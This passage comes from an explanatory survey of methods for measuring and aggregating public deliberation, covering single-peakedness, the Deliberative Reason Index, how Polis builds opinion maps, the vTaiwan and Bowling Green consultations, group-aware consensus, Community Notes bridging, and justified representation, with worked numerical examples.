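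The second step requires people to agree on the facts and on what their words mean, but many political disputes are about these things. Two parties may both favour "equality" but disagree about whether separate retirement ages for men and women promote it.

The third step treats anyone who accepts the line but ranks its middle option low as irrational. Jonathan Aldred objects with the example of someone who prefers both very short and very long hair to medium-length hair. Ottonelli and Porello reply that this person is really judging by something other than length, such as how stylish a haircut looks. This reply saves the theory, but it means nobody can tell that people have agreed on a dimension until they produce the rankings that the agreement was supposed to explain. A resident could also reasonably rank gas last for being neither cheap enough nor clean enough, while seeing the choice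 exactly as everyone else does.

Ottonelli and Porello conclude that meta-agreement, or agreement on what an issue is about, can be harder to reach than agreement on the answer, and less respectful of different worldviews. For example, feminists who support abortion rights and opponents of abortion might both back a ban on one unsafe practice without agreeing on what the issue is about.

This is a strong objection to the idea that a whole public could reach meta-agreement. It is a weaker objection to the poll results, because S can rise when a few more people fit a line, even if many others never do. But it makes S poor evidence of meta-agreement. Nobody asked the Texas participants why they had put conservation above wind power, so two people who fitted the same line may have had different reasons.

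### Simulated discussions

Some researchers have examined the theory with computer simulations, where they know exactly how each participant changes their mind. In *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and Coherent Aggregation*, Rad and Roy (2021) allow participants to rank options as equal. Ordinary single-peakedness then no longer guarantees a consistent majority ranking, but single-plateaued preferences do. A person with such preferences may have several equal favourites side by side on the line, and likes other options less the further they are from those favourites. The simulated discussions tended to bring groups closer to this condition. Rad and Roy argue, however, that meta-agreement doesn't explain the result, because the reasoning that links it to single-peaked preferences fails for single-plateaued ones.

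They also found that discussion can create cycles when participants are strongly biased towards their own opinions. Sahrani (2025), in *Modelling Meta-Agreement through Deliberation*, explains how the model works when there are no ties. Participants take turns to announce their rankings. After each announcement, every listener adopts the ranking r that minimises

b × d(own, r)² + (1 − b) × d(announced, r)²

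where b is the strength of the bias and d is the distance between two rankings. One of the three distances in the study counts the pairs of options that two rankings put in opposite order.

A calculation with b = 0.8 shows how a cycle can arise. Suppose someone who ranks the fuels zyx hears the exact reverse, xyz. The two rankings differ on three pairs, so keeping zyx scores 0.2 × 9 = 1.8. Swapping one neighbouring pair scores 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 4 = 1.6, which is lower, so the listener moves to yzx or zxy. If the announced ranking had differed on only two pairs, keeping zyx would have scored 0.8 and a swap 1.0, so the listener would have kept zyx. With this much bias, people respond only to their exact opposites. Together with xyz, the rankings yzx and zxy form Condorcet's cycle. As more people move, the group can end up with only those three rankings.

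According to the formula, this happens when b is between 0.75 and 0.83. When Sahrani repeated the simulations, groups without a cycle could acquire one under this distance at biases of about 0.73 to 0.85. Below that range, discussion removed every cycle under all three distances.

This result shows that the benefits of discussion depend on how people change their minds, but it isn't an estimate of how often real meetings go wrong. Participants in the model announce rankings without giving reasons, and real people may well be least willing to move towards someone who disagrees with them about everything.

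Sahrani built a second model, in which people also revise their beliefs about where each candidate stands on the issues. Each person repeatedly replaces their opinions with a weighted average of the group's, giving more weight to people they trust. Sahrani tested it on the 247 participants in America in One Room who had answered every question. The event had not collected rankings, and Sahrani had to invent the candidates. In the simulations, S rose and cycles became rarer. But the model predicted individuals' final opinions less accurately than assuming that nobody had changed their mind. It also made opinions converge too strongly, so the rise in S may come mostly from the averaging.

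Researchers have used another group of recent models to study whether discussion leads to a better choice, without assuming a shared line. These models represent people and options as points in a space, where everyone prefers the options nearest to them. In one version, from *Metric Distortion of Small-group Deliberation* (2025), a few randomly chosen people compare two options and pick the one with the smaller total distance. Suppose three residents are at distances of 1, 3 and 3 from coal and 6, 2 and 2 from gas. Two of them prefer gas, but the group picks coal, by a total of 7 to 10, because the first resident is so much farther from gas. A ballot that recorded only which option each resident preferred would miss this difference in strength.

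*Deliberation via Matching* (2025) applies the same approach to discussions between two people. *Anchored Sequential Deliberation* (2026) treats anchoring, the pull of an earlier proposal on later judgements, as a structural bias of deliberation. These models may be more useful than S to an organiser who has a good voting rule and only wants a better result. They assume people can convey how strongly they feel, which is difficult when everyone has a reason to exaggerate.

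### The Deliberative Reason Index

Unlike S, the Deliberative Reason Index takes people's reasons into account, comparing them with their choices. Niemeyer, Veri and colleagues (2023) apply it to 19 forums in *How Deliberation Happens*. Before and after a discussion, participants privately sort 20 to 40 statements about the issue from "most agree" to "most disagree". The statements cover facts, values and beliefs. Participants also rank policy options, usually fewer than ten.

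Researchers then compare the participants two at a time. For each pair, they calculate the correlation between the two people's views on the statements, r, and the correlation between their rankings of the options, q. Each correlation runs from 1 (the same order) to −1 (the reverse order). They plot r across and q upwards, so that each dot represents one pair. *Automatic generation of DRI Statements* (2025) explains that a group is completely consistent if every dot lies on the line where the two are equal. A dot's distance from this 1:1 line is |r − q|/√2. Flechtner (2026), in *The Deliberative Deficit*, gives a formula for the index that amounts to

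DRI = 1 − 2 × (average of |r − q| over all pairs)

Suppose two residents of the power district hold similar views on air quality, bills and the landscape (r = 0.7), but their rankings of the fuels are almost unrelated (q = 0.1). The gap between the two correlations is 0.6, which lowers the index. Two other residents disagree equally about the considerations and the fuels (r = q = −0.4). Their gap is zero because the difference in their rankings matches the difference in their reasons. An average gap of 0.5 gives an index of 0, roughly what random answers produce.

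This index is closer to meta-agreement than S is, but a high value doesn't guarantee a stable winner. Among the original nine residents, q is 1 for two people from the same group and −0.5 for two from different groups. If the correlation between each pair's views on the statements equals their q, the index is at its maximum of 1, but the majority's preferences still form a cycle. A group can also have an S of 1 and a low index if its members copied their rankings from politicians without connecting them to their own views.

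The index rose most clearly, from −0.07 to 0.49, in a citizens' jury on the Bloomfield Track, the rainforest road in Queensland. Its 12 members, who form 66 pairs, considered statements on issues such as whether erosion from the track was permanently damaging coral reefs, then ranked five options, from closing the road to surfacing it with bitumen. Before the discussion, the jurors agreed much more about the considerations than about what to do. Niemeyer and colleagues attribute this gap to misleading claims by both environmental and development interests, which had led people to take sides on the road without weighing everything they cared about. They call this an extreme case, and other forums typically started with higher scores.

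### When the index rises

The index rose in 16 of the 19 forums. In Niemeyer and colleagues' statistical model, taking part in a forum raised it by 0.113 on average. A study in Uppsala, Sweden, had a control group that answered the same surveys at the same times without deliberating. The index rose in both discussion groups but not in the control group.

Group building had a much stronger link with improvement than any other design feature the team compared. The team graded it on a five-level scale. At the fourth level, participants write their own principles for the discussion instead of receiving them from the organisers. At the fifth, which only one of the Uppsala groups reached, they also get training in mindfulness and in noticing how they reason. Longer forums didn't improve more than shorter ones after the team controlled for the other features.

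Group building mattered most on complex issues. Niemeyer and colleagues scored complexity from 1 to 4 by the task's breadth, technical content and geographical scale. Forums on more complex issues improved less unless they had done a lot of group building. Organisers can build the group by letting participants write their own rules, which takes a few hours at most.

A forum's expected effect on policy had no clear influence on its score overall. Forums with more influence over the decision tended to score higher on simple issues and lower on the most complex ones. Niemeyer and colleagues suggest that people who expect to affect a difficult decision start to argue strategically. The differences were significant only between the forums with the most and the least influence, so they are a weak reason to limit a forum's power. Limiting it would also conflict with DemocracyNext's view that a promise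 to act on the result is the best way to attract participants.

Nineteen forums are too few for a statistical model to reliably separate the effects of several design features and their interactions. Organisers who put more effort into group building may also have hired better facilitators or written clearer briefings. A stronger test would randomly assign groups to different levels of group building, using the same issue and survey.

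### Missing answers and rival explanations

The analysis covers 387 of the 722 people who took part in the forums, or 54%. If people who were confused or unhappy with the discussion were less likely to complete both surveys, the published scores are too high. All 19 forums took place in Western countries. Two consisted of stakeholders (people with a direct interest in the issue), but leaving out those two forums didn't change the results.

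Things other than reasoning together might raise the index, such as pressure to conform. Niemeyer and colleagues answer that people who just gave in to the group would change their rankings without changing their views on the considerations, which would lower the index. If they changed both, the index would rise, but the plots also show pairs moving towards the 1:1 line while still disagreeing. Participants also answer in private, so they gain nothing by pretending to agree.

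Information is a more serious alternative explanation. Niemeyer and colleagues concede that it can raise the index by itself and that its effect is hard to separate from that of discussion. They found no sign that participants had also adopted the experts' way of seeing the issue, and argue that this is unlikely when speakers represent different sides.

The index can also rise because people leave. In one forum on climate change, the most committed sceptics left when they realised their views would not prevail, and the group's reasoning scores improved after they had left. A consultation that loses its dissenters is less representative of the public, even if its index rises. Organisers who report the index should therefore also report who dropped out, and calculate the "before" score both for the whole group and for only the people who stayed.

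The choice of statements can similarly hide people's reasons. If the survey in the power district leaves out the pipeline, the farmers' rankings will look inconsistent with their stated views, even though they have a good reason for those rankings. Their answers would lower the index until someone added a statement about the pipeline.

### Discussions between language models

Simulated participants make it easy to repeat a discussion many times. Flechtner examined 1,980 discussions, each among five AI agents, on 12 topics from real citizens' assemblies. The agents were about as respectful as people and about as good at justifying their views. But the index rose only slightly, and mostly on practical questions rather than ethically contested ones.

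The agents also started with about a third as much diversity of opinion as human assemblies. Flechtner measured diversity as the average distance between two participants' answers. This distance usually shrinks during deliberation in human assemblies, but it grew between the agents. Giving the agents different personas did not reproduce the human pattern. So an organiser can't rely on a simulated discussion to predict whether real residents would find a shared way of seeing a question, even if the transcript looks sensible.

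## Mapping opinion groups in an online forum

Proximity to single-peakedness and the Deliberative Reason Index both need a full set of answers from every participant. In an online forum, thousands of people may each vote on only a small part of a growing list, so organisers need another way to find structure in the answers. Polis groups people who vote alike. The groups depend on what participants think and on choices the organiser and the programmers made. In *It Takes Three to Converse*, Gelauff (2026) examines all three influences using the votes from 119 Polis conversations.

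### Setting up a conversation

The organiser starts by writing a prompt. Small and colleagues, who develop Polis, advise against leading questions, such as "Should we ban all guns?", and narrow questions that can only be answered yes or no. They think "What problems are you facing?" can be specific enough for people who share a context, such as a company's employees.

Next, the organiser writes seed statements so the first visitors have something to vote on. The median organiser in Gelauff's sample wrote 23. Some seeds are about the voter personally, such as "I own a cat", and the organiser can mark these so they don't affect the grouping.

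The organiser also chooses how to moderate. Under strict moderation, participants see a new statement only after a moderator accepts it. Otherwise they see it immediately, and a moderator can remove it later. About half the organisers in the sample chose strict moderation. Nobody can edit a statement, so a moderator who wants to fix a typo has to reject the original and post a new version.

Participants see one statement at a time and choose agree, disagree or pass. They can add statements of up to 140 characters but can't reply to anyone, which makes it harder to derail the conversation. Without replies, nobody has to defend a vote, and *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) calls this a "minimally reflective process". In Gelauff's sample, the median first visit lasted four minutes and produced 28 votes. Only about 8.5% of participants demonstrably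 came back, so most early visitors never voted on statements added later.

### From votes to a map

Polis puts the votes in a matrix with one row per participant and one column per statement. Agree counts as +1, disagree as −1 and pass as 0. Suppose six residents of the power district, A to F, vote on four statements:

| Resident | Close the coal plant | Low bills matter most | Build the wind farm | Publish all the costs |
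| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A and B (same votes) | +1 | −1 | +1 | +1 |
| C | +1 | blank | blank | +1 |
| D and E (same votes) | −1 | +1 | −1 | +1 |
| F | −1 | blank | blank | +1 |

The software fills each blank with the average vote on that statement. Both averages are 0 here, so C and F get zeros for bills and wind. Polis normally drops anyone with fewer than seven votes, because a row made mostly of averages would land in the middle of the map whatever the person thinks. The example does not use this rule.

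Principal components analysis then turns the matrix into a map. It first subtracts each column's average, which leaves only zeros in the column about publishing costs. A statement that everyone supports therefore has no effect on the map. The map's first axis is the weighted sum of the columns that varies most from person to person. The weights are 0.64 for closing the coal plant, −0.54 for low bills and 0.54 for the wind farm. A and B score about 1.7 on this axis, C 0.6, F −0.6, and D and E −1.7. The axis accounts for 91% of the variation in the votes, and a second axis, at right angles to the first, accounts for the rest.

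C is closer to the middle than A and B, even though C agrees with them on every statement all three voted on. To compensate, Polis multiplies each person's coordinates by √(m/v), where m is the number of statements and v is how many of them the person voted on. For C this is √(4/2), or 1.41, which moves C from 0.6 to 0.9 on the first axis.

The second axis exists only because of the blanks. If C had voted like A and B on every statement, and F like D and E, all six residents would lie on one line. The correction also pushes C and F further apart on that axis, exaggerating a difference that no resident expressed by voting.

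### From the map to groups

Polis forms groups with the k-means algorithm, which places k centres on the map, assigns each person to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average position of its members, and repeats the last two steps until the groups stop changing. To save time, Polis first uses k-means to sort participants into up to 100 small clusters and then groups those clusters.

Polis tries two to five groups, or fewer in very small conversations, and picks the number with the best average silhouette score. A person's score is (b − a)/max(a, b), where a is their average distance from the members of their own group and b is their average distance from the members of the nearest other group. The score is close to 1 for someone deep inside a well-separated group, and negative for someone who is closer on average to the members of another group. The display changes only after a new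 number of groups has the best average score four times in a row.

In the example, A, B and C form one group and D, E and F the other. To describe a group, Polis looks for statements that its members are unusually likely to support. For group g and statement c, it calculates

P(g, c) = (1 + agree votes in g) / (2 + all votes in g)

R(g, c) = P(g, c) / P(everyone else, c)

R is the representativeness ratio. All three members of the first group want to close the coal plant and nobody else does, so R is (4/5)/(1/5) = 4. For the wind farm, where each group cast only two votes, R is (3/4)/(1/4) = 3. For publishing the costs, R is 1 because both groups support it equally. The added 1 and 2 stop a statement with very few votes from getting an extreme ratio. Polis multiplies R by a measure of statistical confidence and lists the highest-scoring statements. If no statement stands out for agreement,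 it lists those that the group is unusually likely to reject. It can also rank statements by their support across all groups, which the next section covers.

### Which statement comes next

Polis picks each participant's next statement at random, but some have a far better chance than others. A statement's priority is

[a × (1 − p) × (1 + E) × (1 + 2^(3 − n/5))]²

Here n is the number of votes on the statement, a is (agree votes + 1)/(n + 2), and p is (passes + 1)/(n + 2). E is how far from the centre of the map a person would be if they had agreed with this statement and voted on nothing else. The chance that a participant sees the statement next is its priority divided by the total priority of all the statements they haven't voted on.

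The last factor boosts new statements. It starts at 9, falls to 3 after ten votes, and then approaches 1. The factor with E is larger for statements that separate people, and the factor with p is smaller for statements that people tend to skip.

The factor a strongly favours statements that people agree with. After ten votes, a is 11/12 for a statement that everyone supported and 1/12 for one that everyone rejected. If E is the same for both, the supported statement is 11², or 121, times as likely to appear. A statement can therefore end up rarely shown because its first voters happened to oppose it. If 20% of participants support a statement, there is an 11% chance that the first ten voters all oppose it.

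Popular statements get more votes, so the percentage of agree votes across all statements overstates how much people agree. Organisers should instead look at the percentage of agree votes for each statement and how many people voted on it.

Before January 2018, this formula wasn't used and every statement had the same chance. A bug restored equal chances between March 2025 and July 2026. Gelauff suggests using the bug as a natural experiment to study how the formula affects agreement.

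### How the map can mislead

When people cast few votes, the map depends heavily on the filled-in averages. The median conversation in Gelauff's sample had 128 statements and about 33 votes per participant. Two people who never voted on the same statement can end up as neighbours. The square-root correction makes up for some missing votes, but it can overcorrect because the routing formula shows people the most divisive statements first. Small and colleagues report a bug that counted rejected statements as voted on, which almost switched the correction off in heavily moderated conversations. A warning sign is that people's distance from the centre depends mainly on how many votes they cast.

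The method can also create groups where there are none. It always looks for at least two groups, so it divides even participants whose opinions are spread evenly along a line. Polis reported two groups in 75% of the 114 conversations for which Gelauff had the number of groups. Yang and Bachmann describe five groups, the most the software can report, in vTaiwan's 2024 consultation on AI.

The number of groups also depends on the order in which votes arrive, because each calculation starts from the previous one. When Gelauff regrouped the final votes from scratch in 112 conversations, the number of groups stayed the same in 70, rose in 33 and fell in 9. The new numbers aren't necessarily better, but before announcing that the public has two camps, an organiser should repeat the analysis and check whether the map shows a gap between the groups.

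Small minorities easily disappear from a map with two axes. If a share q of voters agree with a statement and the rest disagree, the variance of the votes is 4q(1 − q), which is 1 for an even split but only 0.19 if 5% agree. Suppose farmers are 5% of the participants in the power district and share an objection to the pipeline. Their votes may define a fourth or fifth axis, which Polis doesn't draw. K-means adds to the problem because it can leave some people far from the centre of their group, as Grossi (2026) points out in *Computational Challenges in Scaling Democratic Deliberation*. As an alternative, Grossi discusses fair clustering, which tries to give every sizeable set of people a centre reasonably close to them. Organisers can check how much of the variation the two axes explain, and look for a few people who dissent together on several statements.

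Moderators decide which opinions get onto the map. In Gelauff's sample, they rejected about 45% of the statements participants submitted. The rejected statements had drawn more passes than similar statements in the same conversation, but not significantly more disagreement. This suggests that moderators mostly removed confusing statements rather than unpopular ones, but the comparison covers only statements that had received at least ten votes before their removal. Under strict moderation, a rejected statement gets no votes from other participants, so outsiders can judge the moderator's decisions only by reading the rejected statements.

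As in other open forums, people choose whether to take part, so a group's share of the participants is a poor guide to its share of the public. Polis also usually recognises people by a browser cookie, so it can count someone twice if they clear their cookies.

### Uber in Taiwan

The best-known Polis conversation took place in Taiwan in 2015, when the government had to decide how to regulate UberX, a service in which people drove paying passengers in their own cars. vTaiwan's organisers asked whether UberX had to obey the same laws as taxi and car-rental companies. They invited taxi and Uber drivers, and recruited others through posts and advertisements on social media. Moats and Tseng report in *Sorting a Public* that 1,737 people cast 47,539 votes on 196 statements in a month, filling 14% of the matrix. After moderation and the seven-vote rule, 1,238 people and 98 statements remained.

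Polis reported two groups. One thought Uber was unsafe, illegal and unfair to taxi companies, while the other praised its service and its drivers. The axis separating them accounted for 22% of the variation in the votes. The second axis, which seemed to reflect attitudes to regulation, accounted for 6%, so the map left out more than 70% of the variation.

Both groups agreed that safety came first, that Uber drivers should have liability insurance for their passengers, and that the government should improve taxi services while dealing with Uber. Some of the agreement depended on wording. Uber's opponents rejected the claim that taxi drivers have bad manners, but accepted that taxi services could improve. The groups disagreed about whether Uber already faced enough regulation, although both wanted regulation to be fair. The agreement on insurance was more useful than the agreement on fairness,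 because a ministry can write an insurance requirement into its rules.

Moats and Tseng followed the debate day by day, using groups that a data scientist at Polis recomputed for each date. There were four groups on the first day of official voting, three on the second and two on the third. The moderator's opening statements had raised separate issues, such as Uber's taxes and whether drivers could work for several companies. On the third day, participants began to post statements about whether Uber was better than a taxi, and waves of praise and criticism followed. Despite the ban on replies, many statements read like answers to earlier ones.

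The split into two groups came slightly before the statements became more partisan. Moats and Tseng suspect that showing people two distinct groups strengthened the division, but they accept that it may have been growing anyway. The timing is weak evidence for their suspicion because the early groups were based on few votes, and Gelauff's results suggest that recomputed groups may differ from the ones participants saw. The yes-or-no prompt could also have produced two sides even without the algorithm.

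Moats and Tseng also drew their own diagrams, which link participants to the statements they agreed with. Many links cross between the groups. For example, some of Uber's opponents liked its low fares, and some of its supporters wanted it to follow local rules. Moats and Tseng acknowledge that these diagrams may understate the division because they leave out disagree votes.

Their study also shows how much the moderator could change. Several participants demanded that the government simply enforce the law. The moderator deleted some of these statements, possibly because they were too long, and probably wrote the shorter version that replaced them. The shorter version was that the government should suspend Uber and that citizens needn't give their opinions. It received more disagree votes than any other statement, but people who thought the consultation unnecessary were probably the least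 likely to take part.

vTaiwan is now a much smaller, volunteer-run project without direct government support. People Powered's *vTaiwan's hybrid approach to digital deliberation with AI* reports that its events attract about 50 people, most of them highly educated and between 20 and 40 years old.

### Polis 2.0

Moats and Tseng wanted Polis to use the text of statements as well as the votes, because participants often argue about what the issue is, which an agree or disagree vote can't capture. The original software ignores the text, so it works in any language but can't detect when two statements mean the same thing. In *Opportunities and Risks of LLMs for Scalable Deliberation with Polis* (Small, Vendrov and colleagues, 2023), Polis's developers tested whether Anthropic's Claude could help moderate and summarise conversations.

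Polis 2.0 adds a map that groups statements with similar meanings into topics, and uses language models to name the topics and draft reports. This helps organisers who have thousands of statements to read. But the opinion groups still come from the votes, so better summaries can't fix sparse voting data or an unrepresentative group of participants. Agora, a platform inspired by Polis, instead changes how statements are selected for voting, by letting participants choose which ones to vote on.

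### Bowling Green, Kentucky

Bowling Green has held two large Polis conversations. In the first, *Improving Bowling Green / Warren County* (2018), participants were asked what should change to make the area a better place to live, work and spend time. The local newspaper was a partner, and about 2,000 people took part in a city of 65,000. The Computational Democracy Project's *Townhall meeting in Kentucky turns tables on polarization* reports that national controversies divided the city but residents still agreed on some local issues. That account comes from the non-profit that maintains Polis, and the prompt had steered people towards local issues.

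In 2025, Warren County needed a plan for the next 25 years of rapid growth. It worked with the local consultancy Innovation Engine, the Computational Democracy Project, and Jigsaw, a technology incubator at Google. They used a website to ask people what they wanted to see in the community over that time. Between 14 February and 17 March, 7,890 people cast 1,034,868 votes, according to the official report, *We Asked. You answered*. Jigsaw's *Reimagining the Town Hall Meeting for the AI Age* reports 3,940 ideas.

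The average participant voted 131 times, about four times as often as participants in a typical conversation in Gelauff's sample, but the votes still cover only 3.3% of the possible pairings of 7,890 participants with 3,940 ideas. Sensemaker, Jigsaw's language-model software, sorted the ideas by topic for the official report.

The turnout was equivalent to about 6% of Warren County's roughly 135,000 residents, which is remarkable for a local consultation. Google Cloud's *Warren County, KY is shaping its 25 year plan with Google AI* describes it as equivalent to one in ten residents of Bowling Green, but the county is the fairer comparison because anyone who lived, worked or spent time there could take part. The organisers stored no demographic data, so nobody can check how closely the participants resembled the county's population.

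More than half of the ideas won at least 80% agreement, according to Apolitical's *Using AI to make sense of nearly 8000 residents' ideas*. Low-conflict topics probably explain much of this. The official report counts 330 ideas about entertainment venues and activities and 209 about roads and traffic, but only 32 about integrating immigrants and refugees and 21 about LGBTQ+ support. Residents could also agree to a new museum, a wider road and a bigger park all at once, whereas on a knapsack ballot they might have had to choose among them.

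Agreement is common on Polis generally, so the topics can't be the whole explanation. In Gelauff's sample, 82% of statements with at least ten votes from people other than the author drew more agreement than disagreement. This is a lower threshold than 80% agreement, so the figure isn't directly comparable with Bowling Green's. Most votes were also approvals in the 18 Polis datasets used in *Diverse Committees with Incomplete or Inaccurate Approval Ballots* (2025). Agreement may be common because people write statements they expect others to accept. In Gelauff's sample, 84% of participants' statements won majority agreement, compared with 70% of the organisers' opening statements.

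The Uber conversation also shows that people in a heated dispute can agree on some things while clearly split over the main question. Bowling Green's prompt, by contrast, didn't ask residents to settle any dispute. Its results are good evidence of which improvements would meet little opposition, but they don't show that residents could agree on a divisive issue, or which improvement they would pay for first. A stronger test would ask the same people about a contested local decision with real costs.

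### We the People

Bowling Green's results inspired a national project called We the People, as WNKY's *What Could BG Be results spark national conversation, 'We the People' project* reports. Jigsaw ran it with the Napolitan Institute, founded by the pollster Scott Rasmussen, to mark the 250th anniversary of American independence. Jigsaw's *Scaling Traditional Focus Groups to the Size of the Nation with AI* describes a procedure quite different from that of Polis. Participants answered questions in their own words, responded to one another's ideas, and then voted on propositions that AI had generated from the conversations.

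The first conversation, on freedom and equality, involved 2,409 people, with at least five from each of the 435 congressional districts. They spent a little over an hour each on it and produced 1.6 million words. The Napolitan Institute (2025) reports that 94% felt represented. The share who felt heard by other Americans rose from 40% to 68%, according to Civic Tech Guide's *What Do Freedom & Equality Mean to Americans Today?*. These figures measure satisfaction with the process, which doesn't require participants to agree on much.

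Finally, the participants voted on statements for a Declaration of American Ideals. Rasmussen writes in Townhall's *A 21st Century Declaration of American Ideals* (2026) that a statement needed approval from the representatives of at least two thirds of the districts. This rule was probably less strict than it sounds, because about 60% support nationally would have been enough if support was the same everywhere and a district approved a statement whenever three of its five participants did.

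Some of the statements were also very general. One listed in Power 107's *AI polling* was that everybody should be equal before the law. Supporters and opponents of affirmative action could both vote for that, each believing it supports their position.

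## Selecting statements that represent the whole population

Bowling Green's residents submitted thousands of ideas, far more than a county official will read. Whoever reports on such a forum has to pick perhaps ten or twenty statements, and the selection can differ greatly depending on what the organiser wants it to achieve.

| Aim | Typical rule | What a minority gets |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Most total support | Count agree votes | Nothing, if a majority votes together |
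| Support across groups | Group-aware consensus, or the Community Notes algorithm | The power to keep a statement off the list |
| Proportional representation | Justified representation | A statement it agrees with, if it is large enough |
| No large group strongly opposed | Proportional veto | The power to block its least favourite statements, in proportion to its size |

### Multiplying agreement across groups

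Polis measures support across groups with a score called group-aware consensus. Small and colleagues define it as the product of the estimated agreement in every opinion group:

C(c) = P(1, c) × P(2, c) × … × P(G, c)

Here G is the number of groups, and P(g, c) is Polis's usual estimate, (1 + agree votes in g)/(2 + all votes in g). Suppose 100 residents of the power district form groups of 80 and 20, and all vote on two statements.

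| | Agree, group of 80 | Agree, group of 20 | Total | Group-aware consensus |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Statement 1 | 80 | 2 | 82 | 81/82 × 3/22 = 0.135 |
| Statement 2 | 56 | 14 | 70 | 57/82 × 15/22 = 0.474 |

Statement 1 has more total support, but statement 2 has a much higher product because 70% of each group agrees with it. The Computational Democracy Project's *Group Informed Consensus* explains that the score is designed so that one small group united against a statement can keep it from ranking high, even if every other group supports it unanimously.

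Every group counts equally, whatever its size. One more supporter in the group of 20 would raise statement 2's score by 6.7%, and one more in the group of 80 would raise it by 1.8%. This protects a real minority, but it also gives a few people extra influence if they vote alike on purpose so that the software treats them as a group.

The ranking also depends on how the software divides people into groups. Suppose it splits the group of 80 into the 56 people who agree with statement 2 and the 24 who don't. No votes have changed, but statement 2's score falls to 57/58 × 1/26 × 15/22, or 0.026. Statement 1 still scores 0.129, so it now ranks well above statement 2. The Computational Democracy Project's *Opinion Group* says there is no one right way to detect groups. This matters in practice, because when Gelauff regrouped the final votes, the number of groups often changed. An organiser can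 guard against this by trying several groupings and reporting the statements that score well in all of them.

Scores from different conversations aren't comparable, because each extra group multiplies the score by another number below 1. Support of 70% in every group gives about 0.49 with two groups and 0.17 with five. Statements with few votes can also score too high. With two groups, a statement that nobody has voted on scores 1/2 × 1/2, or 0.25, which is higher than statement 1's score. Organisers should therefore require a minimum number of votes from each group.

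### How Community Notes finds general appeal

Community Notes, the fact-checking system of the social network X, looks for support across political divides without sorting people into fixed groups. Contributors write short notes that correct or add context to misleading posts, and other contributors rate each note as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). Until February 2022, a note needed at least 84% of its raters to call it helpful, as Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri (2026), in *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation*, explain. One political side could meet that threshold alone if enough of its members rated the note. X then switched to a bridging algorithm, which predicts the rating that person u will give note n:

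predicted rating = μ + i(u) + i(n) + f(u) × f(n)

The constant μ is the same for everyone, and i(u) is higher for people who give generous ratings. The algorithm places each person at f(u) and each note at f(n) on a line between two opposing sides. The remaining term, i(n), measures how helpful people find the note after allowing for which side they are on. The algorithm estimates all these numbers from the ratings alone, so nobody has to state their politics. X publishes a note if i(n) is at least 0.40, f(n) is between −0.5 and 0.5, and the note passes some other checks.

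Suppose 90 raters are at −1 on the line and 10 are at +1, and μ + i(u) is 0.3 for all of them.

| | Average rating at −1 | Average rating at +1 | Overall average | i(n) | f(n) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Note A | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.92 | 0.3 | −0.4 |
| Note B | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.5 | 0 |

Note A has the higher average because most of the raters are on the side that likes it. The formula can only match those ratings by treating the note as leaning towards that side. Note A's general appeal is then too low for publication, while Note B's is high enough.

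This calculation leaves out a penalty that pulls the estimates towards zero, especially the estimate of general appeal. In *Needs More Ratings*, Laprevotte (2026) calculates that the penalty has the same effect as adding about nine ratings that show no appeal to every note. A note with ten real ratings then needs an appeal of 0.76 before the penalty, while a note with 100 ratings needs 0.44. The penalty stops a few friends from getting a note published, but it also holds back good notes that few people have seen. Laprevotte examined 529,847 unpublished notes that passed every other check in a reconstruction of the main algorithm. A third of them would be published if they got more ratings of the same quality, but of those at least 180 days old, 69% received no further ratings from qualified raters after their third day.

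The algorithm also assumes that one line can describe the disagreement. In *Two Fault Lines*, Andreou and Sirivianos (2026) refitted the model to 213 million ratings and found a second line, largely independent of left and right, which they interpret as trust in institutions. Among heavily rated notes that hardly divided people politically, X had published 71.5% of those nearest the middle of the second line and 11.7% of those furthest from the middle. The notes at the extremes had low general appeal even when the model included both lines, so X wasn't necessarily wrong to leave them unpublished. But with only one line, the algorithm can't distinguish a note that splits people over trust in institutions from one that few people on any side find helpful.

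### Speed, coverage and effect

X publishes about 9% of proposed notes, on average 26 hours after the post, according to research that Laprevotte cites. By then, roughly 80% of the post's engagement has happened. Meta, which adopted a similar system in 2025, reports publishing 6%.

Notes reduce a post's spread once they appear. Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*, cite one study in which reposts fell by 46% after a note appeared, and another that found a 62% average reduction in spread. The overall effect is much smaller. If one in ten posts with a proposed note eventually shows one, and the note cuts the last 20% of that post's spread by 46%, the total spread of these posts falls by only about 1%. This rough estimate treats every post as equally popular, but it fits research that found limited effects on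 engagement with misinformation across the platform.

AI has increased the number of published notes. X began accepting notes from AI systems in September 2025, and a year later it was publishing 86% more notes per day. In June 2026, a single AI system wrote 52% of the published notes. Miller and colleagues, who work on Community Notes, stress that human ratings still decide which notes appear. Ratings are therefore the scarce resource, and this AI system used 22% of them to produce its 52% of published notes. It may also have shortened the 26-hour delay, since it proposed the first note on 60% of the posts for which other writers also proposed one.

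Laprevotte suggests publishing a note once the evidence for it is at least as strong, on eight measures, as the evidence for several notes that X has already published. In a replay of 857,256 notes, this rule would have published 35,945 that X did not. Raters found these about as helpful as the notes that only X's algorithm published. But when both published a note, the rule was typically only 0.9 hours faster.

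The switch to bridging may also have changed how people rate. Bertani and colleagues compared the months before and after the switch and found that contributors' estimated positions became less sharply split into two camps. Negative interactions rose from 32% to 39% of all interactions, but followed party lines less closely. The pattern held among people who contributed in both periods, which makes new recruits a less likely cause. However, X switched everyone at once, so there was no control group, and the split narrowed gradually over several months in which other things also changed. Independent evaluators gave the later notes higher scores on average, but with only 80 notes from each period, the difference wasn't statistically significant.

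### Justified representation

Bridging produces a list that most sides can accept, but it leaves out whatever they disagree about. A council may instead want a short list that shows the range of opinion. *Justified Representation in Approval-Based Committee Voting* (2014) defines a minimum standard for such a list. If n people vote and the organiser selects k statements, each group of n/k people has a claim to one of them. The list fails if at least n/k people all agree with the same statement but none of them agrees with anything on the list.

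Suppose we are selecting five statements to represent 100 people, so n/k is 20. Sixty residents of the power district agree with five different statements about low bills, 28 people agree only with closing the coal plant, and 12 farmers agree only with moving the pipeline.

| Statements selected | Total agree votes | People who agree with at least one | PAV score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Five on bills | 300 | 60 | 137 |
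| Four on bills, one on coal | 268 | 88 | 153 |
| Three on bills, one on coal, one on the pipeline | 220 | 100 | 150 |

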